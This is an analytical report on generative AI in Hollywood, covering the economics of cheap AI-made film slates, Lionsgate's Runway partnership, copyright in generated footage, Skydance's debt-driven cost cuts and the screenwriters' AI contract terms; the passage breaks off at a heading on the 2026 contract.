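If each of n films has a chance p of becoming a hit, and the films succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 films and a 2% chance each, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The studio would average one hit per 50 films, but it would have a 36% chance of getting none.

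The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% hit rate. At 1%, the chance of at least one hit is 39%, and at 0.5% it is 22%. A rate of 2% looks generous for a typical cheap film. The Sundance Film Festival receives more than 4,000 features a year, many of them made for less than $2 million. If 2% became hits, those submissions alone would produce more than 80 hits a year, and the actual number is far lower. A studio can choose its projects better and get them into more cinemas, so its hit rate should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

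The size of the hit matters as much as its probability. If the other 49 films earn nothing, the hit has to bring the studio $100 million to cover the cost of all 50. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the film would have to sell about $200 million in tickets, 100 times its budget. A $2 million film that sold $20 million in tickets would be a success on its own, but it would pay for only five of the 50.

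Returns on that scale do happen. According to The Diff, a business newsletter, the horror film *Obsession* cost $750,000 and took about 500 times that, or some $375 million, at the box office. One such film would more than pay for the whole slate. But Focus Features, which distributed *Obsession*, bought it after a festival screening, reportedly for about $15 million. That was 20 times what the film cost to make, but still much cheaper than making 50 films to find one like it. If AI lets thousands of outsiders make features, a studio may do better by waiting and buying the best of them.

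Research on film returns partly supports Valenzuela. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999), the economists Arthur De Vany and W. David Walls studied more than 2,000 films and found that a few enormous successes dominate average revenue, so the average is a poor predictor of what any one film will earn. This unpredictability makes a good case for producing more films. But it also makes a slate of 50 much less safe than it sounds, because most slates will contain no enormous success.

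Studios can also reduce the risk by making sequels. The Diff points out that sequels, remakes and adaptations have a narrower range of outcomes than original films, seldom earning either 500 times their budget or nothing. A studio that gave up a *Hunger Games* film to make 50 unknown ones would be trading a fairly dependable return for a much less certain one, though the risk might be worth taking.

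### Marketing and release dates

Valenzuela's sum covers only production. A large studio film can cost another $100 million to market, so suppose that the studio has $200 million for everything:

| Marketing per film | Films at $2 million each | Chance of a hit, at 2% per film | Hit rate needed for a 64% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50 | 64% | 2% |
| $8 million | 20 | 33% | 4.9% |
| $18 million | 10 | 18% | 9.6% |
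| $38 million | 5 | 10% | 18% |

Marketing raises a film's chances, and the last column shows the hit rate it would have to reach. Spending $18 million instead of $2 million to promote each film makes sense only if it raises the hit rate almost fivefold. It might well do that, since few people go to see a film they have never heard of. But the studio would then make 10 films instead of 50 and spend only $20 million of its $200 million on production. Total wages on the films would fall to about $10 million, and most of the budget would go to marketing.

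Good release weekends are also scarce. The Diff says that since *Jaws*, studios have usually opened a film on as many screens as they can, just as its advertising peaks, and hoped for good word of mouth. At that rate, 50 films would fill nearly all the weekends in a year.

The studio could put most of the films on a streaming service, which would cost less in marketing. But streaming services usually pay producers a fixed price, so an unexpected hit wouldn't bring in the money to cover 49 failures. The plan would work better for a company that owns a streaming service, because it could use a hit to win or keep subscribers.

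### When films fail together

The 64% figure also assumes that each film succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the same executives would choose all 50 films, and the same few video models might give many of them a similar look, so audiences could tire of all of them at the same time.

Suppose that in half of all years audiences dislike AI-made films and none becomes a hit, while in the other half each film has a 4% chance. The average is still 2%, or one hit per 50 films, but the chance that a year's 50 films include at least one hit falls from 64% to 44%. The hits all come in the good years, which is hard on a company that has to pay its debts every year. Varying the films' subjects, styles and software would help.

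Competition is a bigger problem. Suppose companies release 1,000 films a year and audiences have the time and money to make 20 of them hits, a rate of 2%. If every studio follows Valenzuela's advice and the total rises to 5,000, the rate falls to 0.4%, and each studio's chance of at least one hit from 50 films drops to 18%. The first studio to try the plan could do well, but if all of them try it, they will need audiences to watch much more, and McKinsey expects total viewing time to level off.

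### What $2 million buys

Half of a $2 million budget would pay for about 10 person-years of work at $100,000 each, enough to employ the 31 people who made *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for about four months. So a $2 million feature is possible, particularly one without expensive actors. If a fifth of each budget went to AI vendors instead of wages, the total payroll for 50 films would fall from $50 million to $30 million.

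The pay would probably be worse too, because SAG-AFTRA allows lower minimum rates on films with budgets up to about $2 million. An actor might get more jobs under Valenzuela's plan but earn less from each.

The big savings producers report are on much more expensive films. Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, an October 2026 article on a Russian film site, describes *Bitcoin*, directed by Doug Liman and starring Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot. Its actors performed on a soundstage, and AI supplied the locations and lighting. The producer Ryan Kavanaugh, whose company runs the stage, says the budget fell from an estimated $200 million to $70 million.

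He also says that the cost of crew, equipment, locations and the like fell by $95 million, from $130 million to $35 million. The other $35 million of the saving must have come mainly from the pay of the stars and other leading creative people, which would have halved from $70 million to $35 million. Generating backgrounds would not halve their pay, so either they accepted less or the $200 million estimate was too high. The production also used 150 AI specialists, whose work replaced some of the lost crew work. Even after these savings, *Bitcoin* cost as much as 35 of Valenzuela's films.

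### Lionsgate's agreement with Runway

Lionsgate, which owns *John Wick*, *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, was the first major studio to make a deal with an AI video company. Meyer (2024) reported the agreement on September 18, 2024, in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*. Runway would further train its existing video model on the studio's library, a process called fine-tuning, to create a version that only Lionsgate could use. The library holds more than 20,000 films and television titles, according to StreamTV Insider's *Lionsgate inks deal with genAI startup Runway*.

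Lionsgate at first had fairly modest plans to use the model for storyboards and other preparation, and for editing and effects. *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation* cites a Lionsgate executive who told The Wall Street Journal that it could save the studio "millions and millions of dollars". Saving $5 million on a single $100 million film would cut its cost by 5%, so the executive was claiming far less than films at a fiftieth of the price.

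Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chairman, had become more ambitious by August 2025, when he told Vulture that he could have AI turn one of the studio's action franchises into a PG-13 anime. "Three hours later, I'll have the movie," he said.

A month later, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that the partnership was in difficulty. A person familiar with it said, "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model", and added that Disney's was too small as well. At an average of 90 minutes each, Lionsgate's 20,000 titles come to 30,000 hours, about as much as users upload to YouTube every hour.

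Runway was adapting a model that had already learned from other video how people walk and how water moves, so the model needed Lionsgate's library only to learn what the studio's films look like. The project probably struggled because Lionsgate wanted whole scenes and trailers, which the underlying model could not yet make reliably, and training on more of the studio's films would not have fixed that. Jonathan Yunger, whose company Arcana Labs combines many vendors' models, told TheWrap that he recommended smaller jobs, such as changing backgrounds or training a custom model on one particular set.

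Some of these limits have since eased. In 2025, Google's Veo 3 made eight-second clips, so a 90-minute film needed at least 675. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips, which reduces the minimum to 180, and accepts up to 50 reference images or other inputs (Dina, 2026, *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*). A director can use these images to show the model how a character or a room should look. A studio therefore has less need for its own model than it did in 2024.

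Rights were the other difficulty, and better software does not solve it. Lionsgate owns its films, but actors may have separate rights in their faces and voices, and writers and directors may have claims too. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that studio lawyers were probably erring on the side of "seeking permission rather than forgiveness". An actor such as Keanu Reeves might reasonably expect a say before anyone trains a model to reproduce him. Writers have since argued that they should be paid when studios license scripts for training.

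Lionsgate said in 2025 that it was pursuing AI in several areas as planned and that the Runway deal was not exclusive. In June 2026, Runway (2026) announced a larger partnership. Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, and the two companies agreed to develop new projects together, beginning with a series of short episodes based on a Lionsgate franchise. They did not say which franchise or when the series would come out, according to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. They do not appear to have released it since.

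Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio's IP* notes that Lionsgate put no cash into Runway, so it presumably gained its stake in exchange for access to its franchises, its business as a customer or the use of its name. Lionsgate now profits if Runway's value rises, so its executives' praise for the software deserves the same caution as Valenzuela's.

In the June announcement, Valenzuela said that the studios most serious about AI treat it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". That is consistent with his April argument, in which the studio spends the same $100 million. It is less consistent with the millions that Lionsgate hoped to save, or with Burns's 2024 praise of Runway for "capital efficient" production. So far, the partnership has led to plans for a series of shorts, but not to a slate of cheap features.

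Anson Funds, an investor that campaigns for changes at the companies it invests in, is pressing Lionsgate to go further. Bryant (2026), in *Lionsgate Activist Investor Urges Studio to Embrace AI or Sell Itself*, reports that Anson wrote to the board in July 2026, complaining that Lionsgate's shares fall when new video models come out because investors expect AI to do studios more harm than good. Anson thinks the library could earn money from licensing, and Dina cites Disney's deal with OpenAI as proof of a market, but that deal had already collapsed, so it is weak evidence. Licensing old films to AI companies could please shareholders, but it would not in itself pay anyone to make new ones.

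Lionsgate announced an animated *John Wick* prequel in November 2026, with Reeves returning to the role (Taylor, 2026, *‘John Wick’ Animated Prequel Film Officially in the Works at Lionsgate*). The film is a new story made with Reeves's agreement, and it will take considerably longer to make than the three hours Burns gave for his anime.

### Copyright in generated footage

Burns's three-hour film would have had a legal problem even if the software had worked. US copyright protects only what a human author creates. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a machine cannot be an author. The Copyright Office concluded early that year that writing prompts does not, on its own, give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. A person can still own the human contributions to a work that contains generated material:

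| Part of the film | Whether copyright protects it |
|---|---|
| A script by a human writer | Yes |
| Footage of actors that a crew filmed | Yes |
| A shot generated from a written prompt alone | No |
| A shot generated from an artist's drawing | The parts of the drawing still recognisable in it |
| The choice and order of shots | Yes, if a person made it creatively |
| Changes an artist makes to a generated shot | Yes, if they are creative enough |

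The Copyright Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from an image generator. In 2023 it protected the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures. A film made the same way would have a "Swiss cheese copyright", a term Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor at Cardozo, used when TheWrap asked him about Burns's remark.

Someone who pirated the entire film would still infringe the copyright in the script and the editing, but a rival could copy an unprotected shot or sell toys of a character generated entirely by AI. That is a problem for studios because they sell a film repeatedly over decades to broadcasters, streaming services and toy companies, and each buyer wants to know that others cannot use the same material for free. A studio also has to disclose any substantial generated material when it registers the copyright.

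The gaps in copyright protection do least harm to existing franchises. Lionsgate already owns the character John Wick and would still own him if it generated a film about him, so nobody else could sell their own version. A new character has no existing copyright to protect it. Valenzuela's plan relies on new films finding an audience, and the studio is likely to own less of each film if fewer people work on it. The producers of *Critterz* dealt with this by having artists draw everything first, which is sensible but would add labour to every film.

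### Whether audiences will watch

People who promote AI films often cite figures that don't measure demand for them. The producer Michael Shamberg, in his column for TheWrap, cites a poll in which 72% of respondents wanted more original films in cinemas, but that applies to any original film, however it was made. He also says that AI video shorts get billions of views and shares a day. Those shorts are free and mostly very short, so their popularity is a poor guide to whether people will pay to see an AI film in a cinema.

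Dhillon (2025), a venture capital investor, argues in *AI video has come for Hollywood. Is it ready?* that consumers have embraced AI video, on the grounds that OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. After Dhillon wrote this in November 2025, the app lost half its users and closed. Even its early popularity was mainly evidence that people enjoyed making clips of themselves and their friends, at least for a few weeks.

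Surveys of general attitudes suggest some wariness. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text. Seventy-six percent said it was extremely or very important, and 53% were not confident that they could tell. The question did not mention films, and people who want to know whether AI made something may still be willing to watch it. Answers to a question about "films made with AI" would also be hard to interpret, because the phrase could mean anything from using AI to remove a microphone from a shot to making a film with no actors.

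Steven Soderbergh thinks much of the hostility is about the method, not the result. He used about ten minutes of generated images in a documentary about John Lennon's last interview. According to Фильм Про, he told critics he thought the discussion would have been very different if the same images had taken two years and $2.5 million to make with conventional effects. He is probably right, but audiences sometimes care how a film is made, and studios have to sell to those audiences. Фильм Про concludes that a wide gap remains between the industry's interest in AI and viewers' wish to see the results.

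Films and series that mix AI with real actors have found audiences. Amazon said that 22 million people watched *House of David* in its first 17 days, though that season used AI for fewer than a tenth of its effects shots. By July 2026, *Young Washington* had sold tickets worth about twice its production budget. After cinemas took their half, the rest roughly covered the production but not the marketing. Both show that viewers will accept generated settings around actors they can see are real, or at least won't notice or mind enough to stay away.

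Neither film is much like the 50 that Valenzuela describes. *Young Washington* cost about ten times as much as one of them and had a conventional cast. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a closer test, but it opened only in December 2026, in a single cinema.

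## David Ellison's Skydance: AI savings in a company with large debts

On November 9, 2026, Skydance, which owns Paramount and Warner Bros., set out a plan to cut its annual costs by at least $6 billion within three years. The company owes $87 billion. David Ellison, who runs it with Ynon Kreiz, says AI will make production faster and cheaper without replacing artists. He has also promised more than 30 films a year.

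A studio can spend its savings from AI on more films or keep them, but Skydance has less freedom to choose than Netflix or Amazon. Ward (2026) reports in *Skydance Lays Out Four-Part Plan for at Least $6 Billion in Savings* that the company intends to repay debt with the cash left after reinvestment and its current dividend. The number of new films therefore depends on how much Ellison reinvests before repaying debt.

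### How Skydance came to owe $87 billion

Ellison's production company, Skydance Media, merged with Paramount in August 2025. Cord Cutters News' *Paramount Releases First Financial Report Since Skydance Merger* values the deal at $8.4 billion. Shortly before the merger, Skydance (2025) assured three US senators that the deal would strengthen Paramount's balance sheet.

Ellison then tried to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, a much larger company. Warner had agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix, but Paramount offered more for the whole company and Netflix withdrew. The purchase, worth about $110 billion including Warner's existing debts, closed on October 6, 2026, and the combined company took the name Skydance. It owns CBS, CNN and HBO.

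After the deal, Skydance had about $10 billion in cash, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Skydance details cost cuts, sets streaming bundle for early next year* (2026), so its net debt is about $77 billion. The merger is complete, but a group of consumers wants a court to unwind it. *Skydance Sued Again* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that they refiled their antitrust suit in November and added the $6 billion of cuts to their complaints.

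### Where the savings come from

Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, gives the company's breakdown of the $6 billion, and Ward adds what Skydance expects to spend in each area this year:

| Area | Spending in 2026 | Planned annual saving | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate overhead and property | $8 billion | $2.2 billion | 28% |
| Technology | $4 billion | $1.4 billion | 35% |
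| Outside suppliers | $9 billion | $1.4 billion | 16% |
| Marketing | $5 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
| Total | $26 billion | $6 billion | 23% |

Most of these savings are what any merger of two similar companies would produce. Skydance has two finance departments, two streaming systems and more offices than it needs. It plans to combine departments, remove layers of management, give up office space and bargain harder with fewer suppliers. It will keep its production lots.

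AI is involved in two of the four areas, administrative work and programming. Skydance has not disclosed how much it expects AI to save, or how much of the $6 billion is pay. Corporate overhead and technology together account for $3.6 billion of the savings. If AI supplied a third of that, which seems generous given how much duplication there is to remove, it would save $1.2 billion, a fifth of the total.

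Ellison indicated that the forecasts do not yet include any savings from AI in production, according to Lang, so none of the $6 billion depends on cheaper film-making. If the tools work as he expects, those savings will be extra, and he could spend them on films without breaking a promise to lenders. But they would also be the easiest money to use if the other savings fall short.

### Layoffs

Skydance has offered buyouts to employees, and it confirmed layoffs in the week it published the plan. It does not appear to have given a total for the job cuts. If half of the $2.2 billion in corporate savings came from jobs that cost $150,000 a year each, Skydance would cut about 7,300 jobs. Los Angeles County has estimated that about 4,500 local film and television jobs could be lost over three years, though it stressed that this was not a layoff forecast (EconoTimes, *Skydance Targets $6 Billion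 in Synergies as Merger Job Risks Emerge*, 2026).

The main stated reason is overlap between the companies, as it was at Paramount the year before. In an open letter in August 2025, Ellison said he planned to save on labour, property, purchasing and technology (quoted in NewscastStudio, *Ellison publishes open letter about future of Paramount Skydance*, 2025). By November, Paramount had laid off 1,000 people and expected to shed another 1,600 jobs by selling businesses in Argentina and Chile, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Paramount Skydance shares climb as streaming bet takes center stage* (2025). In a memo to staff, Ellison attributed some of the cuts to redundancies. Paramount (2025) also raised its savings target in November from $2 billion to at least $3 billion, so the present target of "at least" $6 billion may rise too.

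As at Netflix and Amazon, these cuts fall mainly on permanent staff. Work for film crews and effects artists depends on how many films and series Skydance orders and how much labour each one needs. The supplier cuts could also affect them if the $9 billion includes effects companies. Skydance does not appear to have said whether it does.

### What Ellison expects from AI

On the November earnings call, Ellison said that AI could be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history" and have a bigger effect than computer graphics did in the 1990s. He also called it "a tool for artists" that would never replace them (Russell, 2026, *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become the biggest*). He expects every discipline in the business to use AI and become more productive.

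Ellison's promise to artists does not cover how many of them will have work. That number depends on how much work the studio orders, as it does with Cameron's hope of doubling artists' speed. Ellison argues that cheaper production would let studios take more risks on original films. The computer graphics he cites did not have that effect, because studios spent the gains on more elaborate images.

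In March, Ellison suggested another use for the savings: a studio could use AI to make the same film 15 or 20 times and learn from audiences which version works best (Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*). If AI cut the labour in each version by 90%, making 15 versions from scratch would take one and a half times as much work as one conventional film, but they would share a script, a cast and most of their footage, so the total would be much lower. The studio would still release only one film, so no additional writer or director would get a chance. Barmack expects every union and director to oppose letting AI judge taste.

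Ellison's family has a large interest in AI's success. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which is spending billions on data centres for AI. Larry Ellison's Oracle fortune also backs Skydance. Elon Musk, who has an AI company, has reportedly invested about $1 billion in Skydance (EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports Musk Put About $1 Billion Into Skydance* (2026)).

### The promise of more than 30 films

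Ellison's promise to release more films has held up better than most promises about AI. In November 2025, Paramount committed to releasing at least 15 films a year from 2026, according to Quartr's *Paramount Skydance (PSKY) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. It had released eight in 2025. Skydance (2026) told shareholders that Paramount would reach 15 in 2026. Ellison therefore cut jobs while nearly doubling the film schedule, before AI could have saved much.

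Cheng, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt*, report the larger promise, which Ellison and Kreiz made on the day the Warner deal closed. Warner released about 11 films in 2025, so the two studios released about 19 between them. Increasing that to the promised 30 would be a rise of 58%. If the new films were as large as the old ones, labour per film could fall by 37% before total film work dropped below its 2025 level. That is far more than the 5% to 10% productivity gains media executives found in their own trials, so film workers would very probably gain if Ellison kept this promise.

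It is a less dramatic increase over a longer period. Warner and Paramount released roughly 30 films between them in 2019, before the pandemic.

A count of releases can also overstate the work a studio provides. Skydance listed six films for the last two months of 2026, including *Focker-in-Law*, which Paramount is only distributing abroad. Buying or distributing a film that someone else made raises the count without creating a job on a set. The promise doesn't cover television either, where Skydance is one of the world's largest producers, so the company could release 30 films and still employ fewer people by ordering fewer series.

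There is little sign yet of the original films that lower costs are supposed to encourage. Seven of the nine 2027 films that Skydance named in its November letter to shareholders are sequels, prequels or other franchise films, including *Sonic the Hedgehog 4* and *A Minecraft Movie Squared*. The list is weak evidence of what Ellison will commission, because companies tend to pick their best-known titles for such letters and executives chose most of these films before the merger.

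Unions and cinema owners doubted that a merged company would make more films. When Paramount's interest in Warner became public in 2025, the WGA warned that combining Warner with another major studio would be disastrous for writers, who would have one fewer buyer for their scripts. Cinema United, the cinema owners' trade group, argued that such mergers leave its members with fewer films to show. After Disney bought most of Fox in 2019, the two studios released far fewer films than they had as separate companies, though the pandemic accounts for part of the drop.

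Ellison's main reply to both groups is his promise of 30 films. "We are not coming together to manage decline," he told employees on the day the deal closed, while warning of difficult decisions (Manfredi (2026), in *Skydance CEOs Tease 'Aggressive' Content Investment, 'Difficult Decisions' to Come*). Skydance has kept separate creative teams at the two studios, under one management. It may not sell or close either studio, according to The Business Index's *David Ellison's $110 Billion Hollywood Giant Now Has to Find $6 Billion* (2026). Writers should therefore still have two teams to pitch to, but both teams now answer to the same executives and draw on the same budget.

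### How much the lenders take

Skydance owes money on many bonds and loans at different rates. Its credit is still below the investment grade it hopes to reach, so an average of 5% to 7% is a reasonable assumption:

| Average interest rate | Yearly interest on $87 billion | Share of the $6 billion saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.4 billion | 73% |
| 6% | $5.2 billion | 87% |
| 7% | $6.1 billion | 102% |

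At 6%, one year's interest on the debt is about what Amazon spent producing 133 films over five years. Paramount and Warner were already paying part of that interest before the merger, so the deal did not add all of it. But even the full $6 billion would cover little more than the interest.

The full savings will take some time to achieve. Skydance expects to spend about $4 billion on one-off costs to achieve them, including $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027. If the savings build up evenly, they will be worth about $2 billion that year, and the one-off costs will use up most or all of that.

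The company has also promised to reduce its net debt to three times its annual EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by the end of 2029. Manfredi (2026), in *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?*, reports that the plan includes EBITDA of at least $12 billion. At $12 billion, net debt could be no more than $36 billion, so Skydance would have to cut it by $41 billion in about three years. If the $6 billion of savings were additional to this and raised EBITDA to $18 billion, the limit would be $54 billion and Skydance would have to cut $23 billion.

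Keeping a permanent saving of $100 million a year brings Skydance as close to this target as repaying $300 million of debt. If Ellison spends the $100 million on another film, the film's cost counts against EBITDA, and the benefit disappears unless the film earns back its cost.

Profitable films help with the debt, which is the best argument for making more of them. Skydance expects Paramount's 2026 films to earn over $500 million more in their lifetimes than its 2025 films. If S&P Global is right that the 2025 films will lose $85.5 million, the 15 films of 2026 should make about $415 million, or $28 million each. But even 30 films a year at that rate would earn only about $830 million, less than a fifth of a year's interest on the company's debt at 6%. A run of bad films can also lose money quickly. Skydance warned that Warner's films could reduce its profit by up to $200 million in the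 last quarter of 2026, and its shares fell 8.7% the next day (EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026)).

The experts Manfredi consulted doubted that Skydance could meet its financial targets without more cost cuts, new investment from shareholders or sales of parts of the business. *The Skydance Squeeze* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports similar doubts. New investment or a sale of cable channels would relieve the financial pressure without affecting film production. Further cost cuts might affect it, because the present plan covers only $26 billion of Skydance's more than $50 billion in total expenses, and much of the rest must be the cost of films, series and sports.

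Repaying debt could also help production later. At 6% interest, each $10 billion that Skydance repays saves $600 million a year, enough to make six films at $100 million each. Writers and crews would face several lean years before any new work, and Ellison would still have to choose to spend the savings on films.

### Which figures to watch in 2027

Skydance will give its first annual forecast for the combined company when it reports its results for the last quarter of 2026. Four sets of figures over the following year would help to show whether production or debt is getting the money:

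| Figure | If production comes first | If debt comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Films that Skydance makes itself | Rises towards 30, at similar budgets | Stays well short of 30, or gets there only because budgets shrink |
| Series and episodes ordered | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Spending on films and series, without sports | Rises faster than inflation | Flat or falling |
| Net debt | Falls slowly from $77 billion | Falls quickly as production spending falls |

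The content spending figure is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues' headline puts it at $40 billion, while Manfredi's account of the plan puts it at "over $30 billion" a year. The two figures may count different things or refer to different years, but the gap between them is larger than the total planned savings. Sports rights could also inflate the total, as live events do at Netflix.

Films take about two years to make, so most of those released in 2027 will reflect decisions from before the merger. The films Ellison approves in 2027, for release in 2028 and 2029, will be better evidence because he will choose them when the one-off costs are highest and the deadline for reducing the debt is approaching.

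## Screenwriters: their objections and their 2023 and 2026 contracts

If studios make more films, screenwriters could gain more than most film workers, because even a cheap film needs a script. But they worry that AI will write part of the script, and that studios will then pay writers less and hire fewer of them. They also want a share of the money when companies train AI on writers' existing scripts.

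The Writers Guild of America has agreed to two contracts covering AI with the studios, one to end its 148-day strike in 2023 and another in 2026. They protect a writer's minimum fee and credit fairly well. They do much less to protect the number of writers a studio hires, and they don't guarantee payment for training AI on writers' work.

### Pay for training on scripts

The guild's broadest complaint is that AI companies have trained models on its members' scripts without permission or payment. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop this "AI theft", according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. It needed their help because a studio normally owns the copyright in a script it commissions and is therefore the one that can sue. But during the 2023 talks, The Wall Street Journal reported that studio executives did not want to give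 up the right to train their own tools on the scripts, because they believed technology companies were already doing so.

In October 2026 the guild joined the actors', directors' and musicians' unions in a court brief supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. A win for the newspaper would help whoever owns the scripts, usually the studios, but writers would still need a contract to get a share.

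John August, a screenwriter who co-chaired the guild's 2026 negotiating committee, accepts that the companies own the copyrights. But in remarks that ArcaMax published before the talks, he said that writers are "owed money". He bases this claim on residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses a film or programme. In The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, he argues that licensing scripts to an AI company is another way of making money from the same work.

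A studio could reply that the contract lists the uses that earn residuals, and training is not one of them. The argument that it has already paid for the script is weak, because a studio has also paid for every film it sells to television and still owes residuals on those sales.

The sums might be small in any case. When a cinema film goes to television or streaming, its credited writers share 1.2% of the distributor's receipts, according to the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). If a studio licensed its scripts for $100 million and paid at that rate, writers would get $1.2 million, which in an equal split is less than $110 for each of the guild's more than 11,000 members. Writers could reasonably ask for more, since an AI model, unlike a rerun, might compete with their next scripts. But even ten times as much would not make up for many lost jobs.

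Some writers want governments to act. *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure* (Woodley, 2026) reports a September speech in which the British screenwriter Jack Thorne complained that his government was "staring at AI with eyes wider than Bugs Bunny". The title refers to the fencing-off of common land that English villagers had farmed. The comparison is not exact because, unlike the villagers, who lost their fields, writers still have their scripts and stand to lose future work.

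Some people promoting AI accept part of this case. Katzenberg has urged artists to negotiate over consent, credit and pay. The producer Cary Woods, whose films include *Kids*, calls artists' concerns about ownership, compensation and consent legitimate in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026). The argument with them is mostly about who should pay and how much.

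### Cheap rewrites, lost credit and fewer first jobs

Writers also feared that a studio would generate a draft with AI, call it a screenplay and hire a writer to fix it. The writer might have to replace nearly every line, but the studio would owe only the minimum fee for a rewrite, which is far below the minimum for a new script.

Credit was at risk for the same reason. If a machine's draft counted as source material, as a novel does, the writer would get credit only for adapting it and could earn less. A writer credited with an original story may qualify for "separated rights", which include payments for sequels. Residuals also depend on credit. If a film's later sales to television and streaming bring in $10 million, its credited writers share $120,000.

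The studios conceded much of this during the strike. Under their August 2023 offer, using AI on a script would not have reduced a writer's pay, according to Fortune (2023).

They have offered less on the number of jobs. Written By, the guild's magazine, describes a fear that studios would use AI to give more work to fewer writers. Junior writers are the most at risk. Many learn the job in a television writers' room, where a team plans a season together and the newest members do research, take notes and draft outlines. AI could threaten those jobs just by producing a usable summary of the morning's discussion, even if it can't write a good script.

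Investors reply that cheaper production will lead to more series, and so to more writers' rooms. That would help junior writers only if the new series hired them, and a series made cheaply may well have a very small room.

The guild's contract, unlike the Animation Guild's, sets minimum staff sizes for television. In the 2026 talks, the guild hoped to raise the minimum number of people in a writers' room, but WGA's summary of the deal lists no such increase. The guild did extend a rule that requires studios to keep two writers, besides the showrunner, employed during filming, which will cover more streaming and pay-television series from 2027. The rule helps writers learn how a set works, whether or not anyone uses AI.

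### Writers who use the tools

Woods sees AI as another tool, like sound, digital cameras and computer graphics, none of which removed the need for creative vision. But those earlier tools could not write a scene, so the comparison is less reassuring for writers than for directors.

Some screenwriters use AI willingly. In an essay for the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), a member of a panel on AI and screenwriting recalls that the other panelists discussed using it in their work but agreed that the human author came first. The essayist had expected some of them to side with AI. Katzenberg says leading showrunners are more enthusiastic.

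A writer who explained the 2023 contract to LAist said of AI, "Every writer I know loathes it", but added that it might turn out to be useful for something like research. The guild therefore left its members free to use it.

### The terms that ended the 2023 strike

The guild first proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts at all. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice. The two sides ended up with a new part of the contract, Article 72, whose full text appears in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). Its main terms are:

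1. AI is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and other work by writers.
2. A company that tells a writer to base a script on AI-generated text has to disclose where the text came from.
3. That text cannot reduce the writer's pay, count as source material when the guild decides credits, or disqualify the writer from separated rights.
4. A company cannot require a writer to use a program that writes script material. It can require other programs, such as a plagiarism checker.
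5. Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the result counts as their own work.
6. Both sides keep whatever legal rights they have over training.
7. Each company must meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI.

The sixth term postponed the argument about training. It lets the guild claim that training infringes rights some writers have kept in their scripts, but the studios do not have to agree.

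The guild's summary overstates the 2023 deal. WGA (2023) told members that a company must tell them if AI generated "any materials" it gives them. Article 72 covers only text that the company wants the writer to use as the basis for a script, so an executive who had a chatbot write notes on a draft might not have to mention it. The summary also states that AI can't write or rewrite literary material. A studio can still generate a script under Article 72, which only removes most of the financial reason to do so.

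### What a writer earns for rewriting an AI draft

If a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI for a $20 million film and tells a writer to rewrite it, Article 72 makes the studio pay as if the draft did not exist. At the rates in force until May 2027, the studio owes $103,822 for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because it supplied no story of its own, which AMPTP (2026) lists as "No Assigned Material". The total of $126,899 is almost three times the $46,152 minimum for rewriting a screenplay.

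| Cost of the film | New script, or rewrite of an AI draft | Ordinary rewrite | "Page-one" rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million or more | $126,899 | $46,152 | $57,500 |
| Under $5 million | $61,990 | $30,273 | $31,500 |

The rate in the last column is new in 2026 and applies when a contract specifies that the writer will replace all or nearly all of an existing script. Even that rate is less than half of what the AI rule guarantees on a larger film.

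If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, it can pay the ordinary rewrite fee, because a person wrote that version. Starting from an AI draft therefore saves the studio nothing on minimum fees, though it may save time.

The same rule applies to television. If a network studio gives a writer an AI-generated story for an hour-long episode, it must pay at least $47,460 for story and script, instead of $31,225 for the script alone.

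These are minimums, and established writers negotiate higher fees. A studio that would have offered $500,000 for an original script could offer $200,000, arguing that it already has a draft, and Article 72 would not prevent this. The rule also depends on the studio being honest about where the draft came from.

The rule may also have a gap, because it covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio is not allowed to publish a draft to evade the rule, but a writer would have to show that this was the studio's reason. If a studio hires someone to turn a popular AI-written web series into a film, the series might count as source material.

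Even so, writers would gain from Cristóbal Valenzuela's plan to replace one $100 million film with 50 films costing $2 million each. At minimum rates, the 50 scripts would earn them about $3.1 million in total. The gain would be smaller than the table shows, because one expensive film often employs several writers at well above the minimum. But few other film workers have a minimum fee that AI cannot reduce.

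### The 2026 contract

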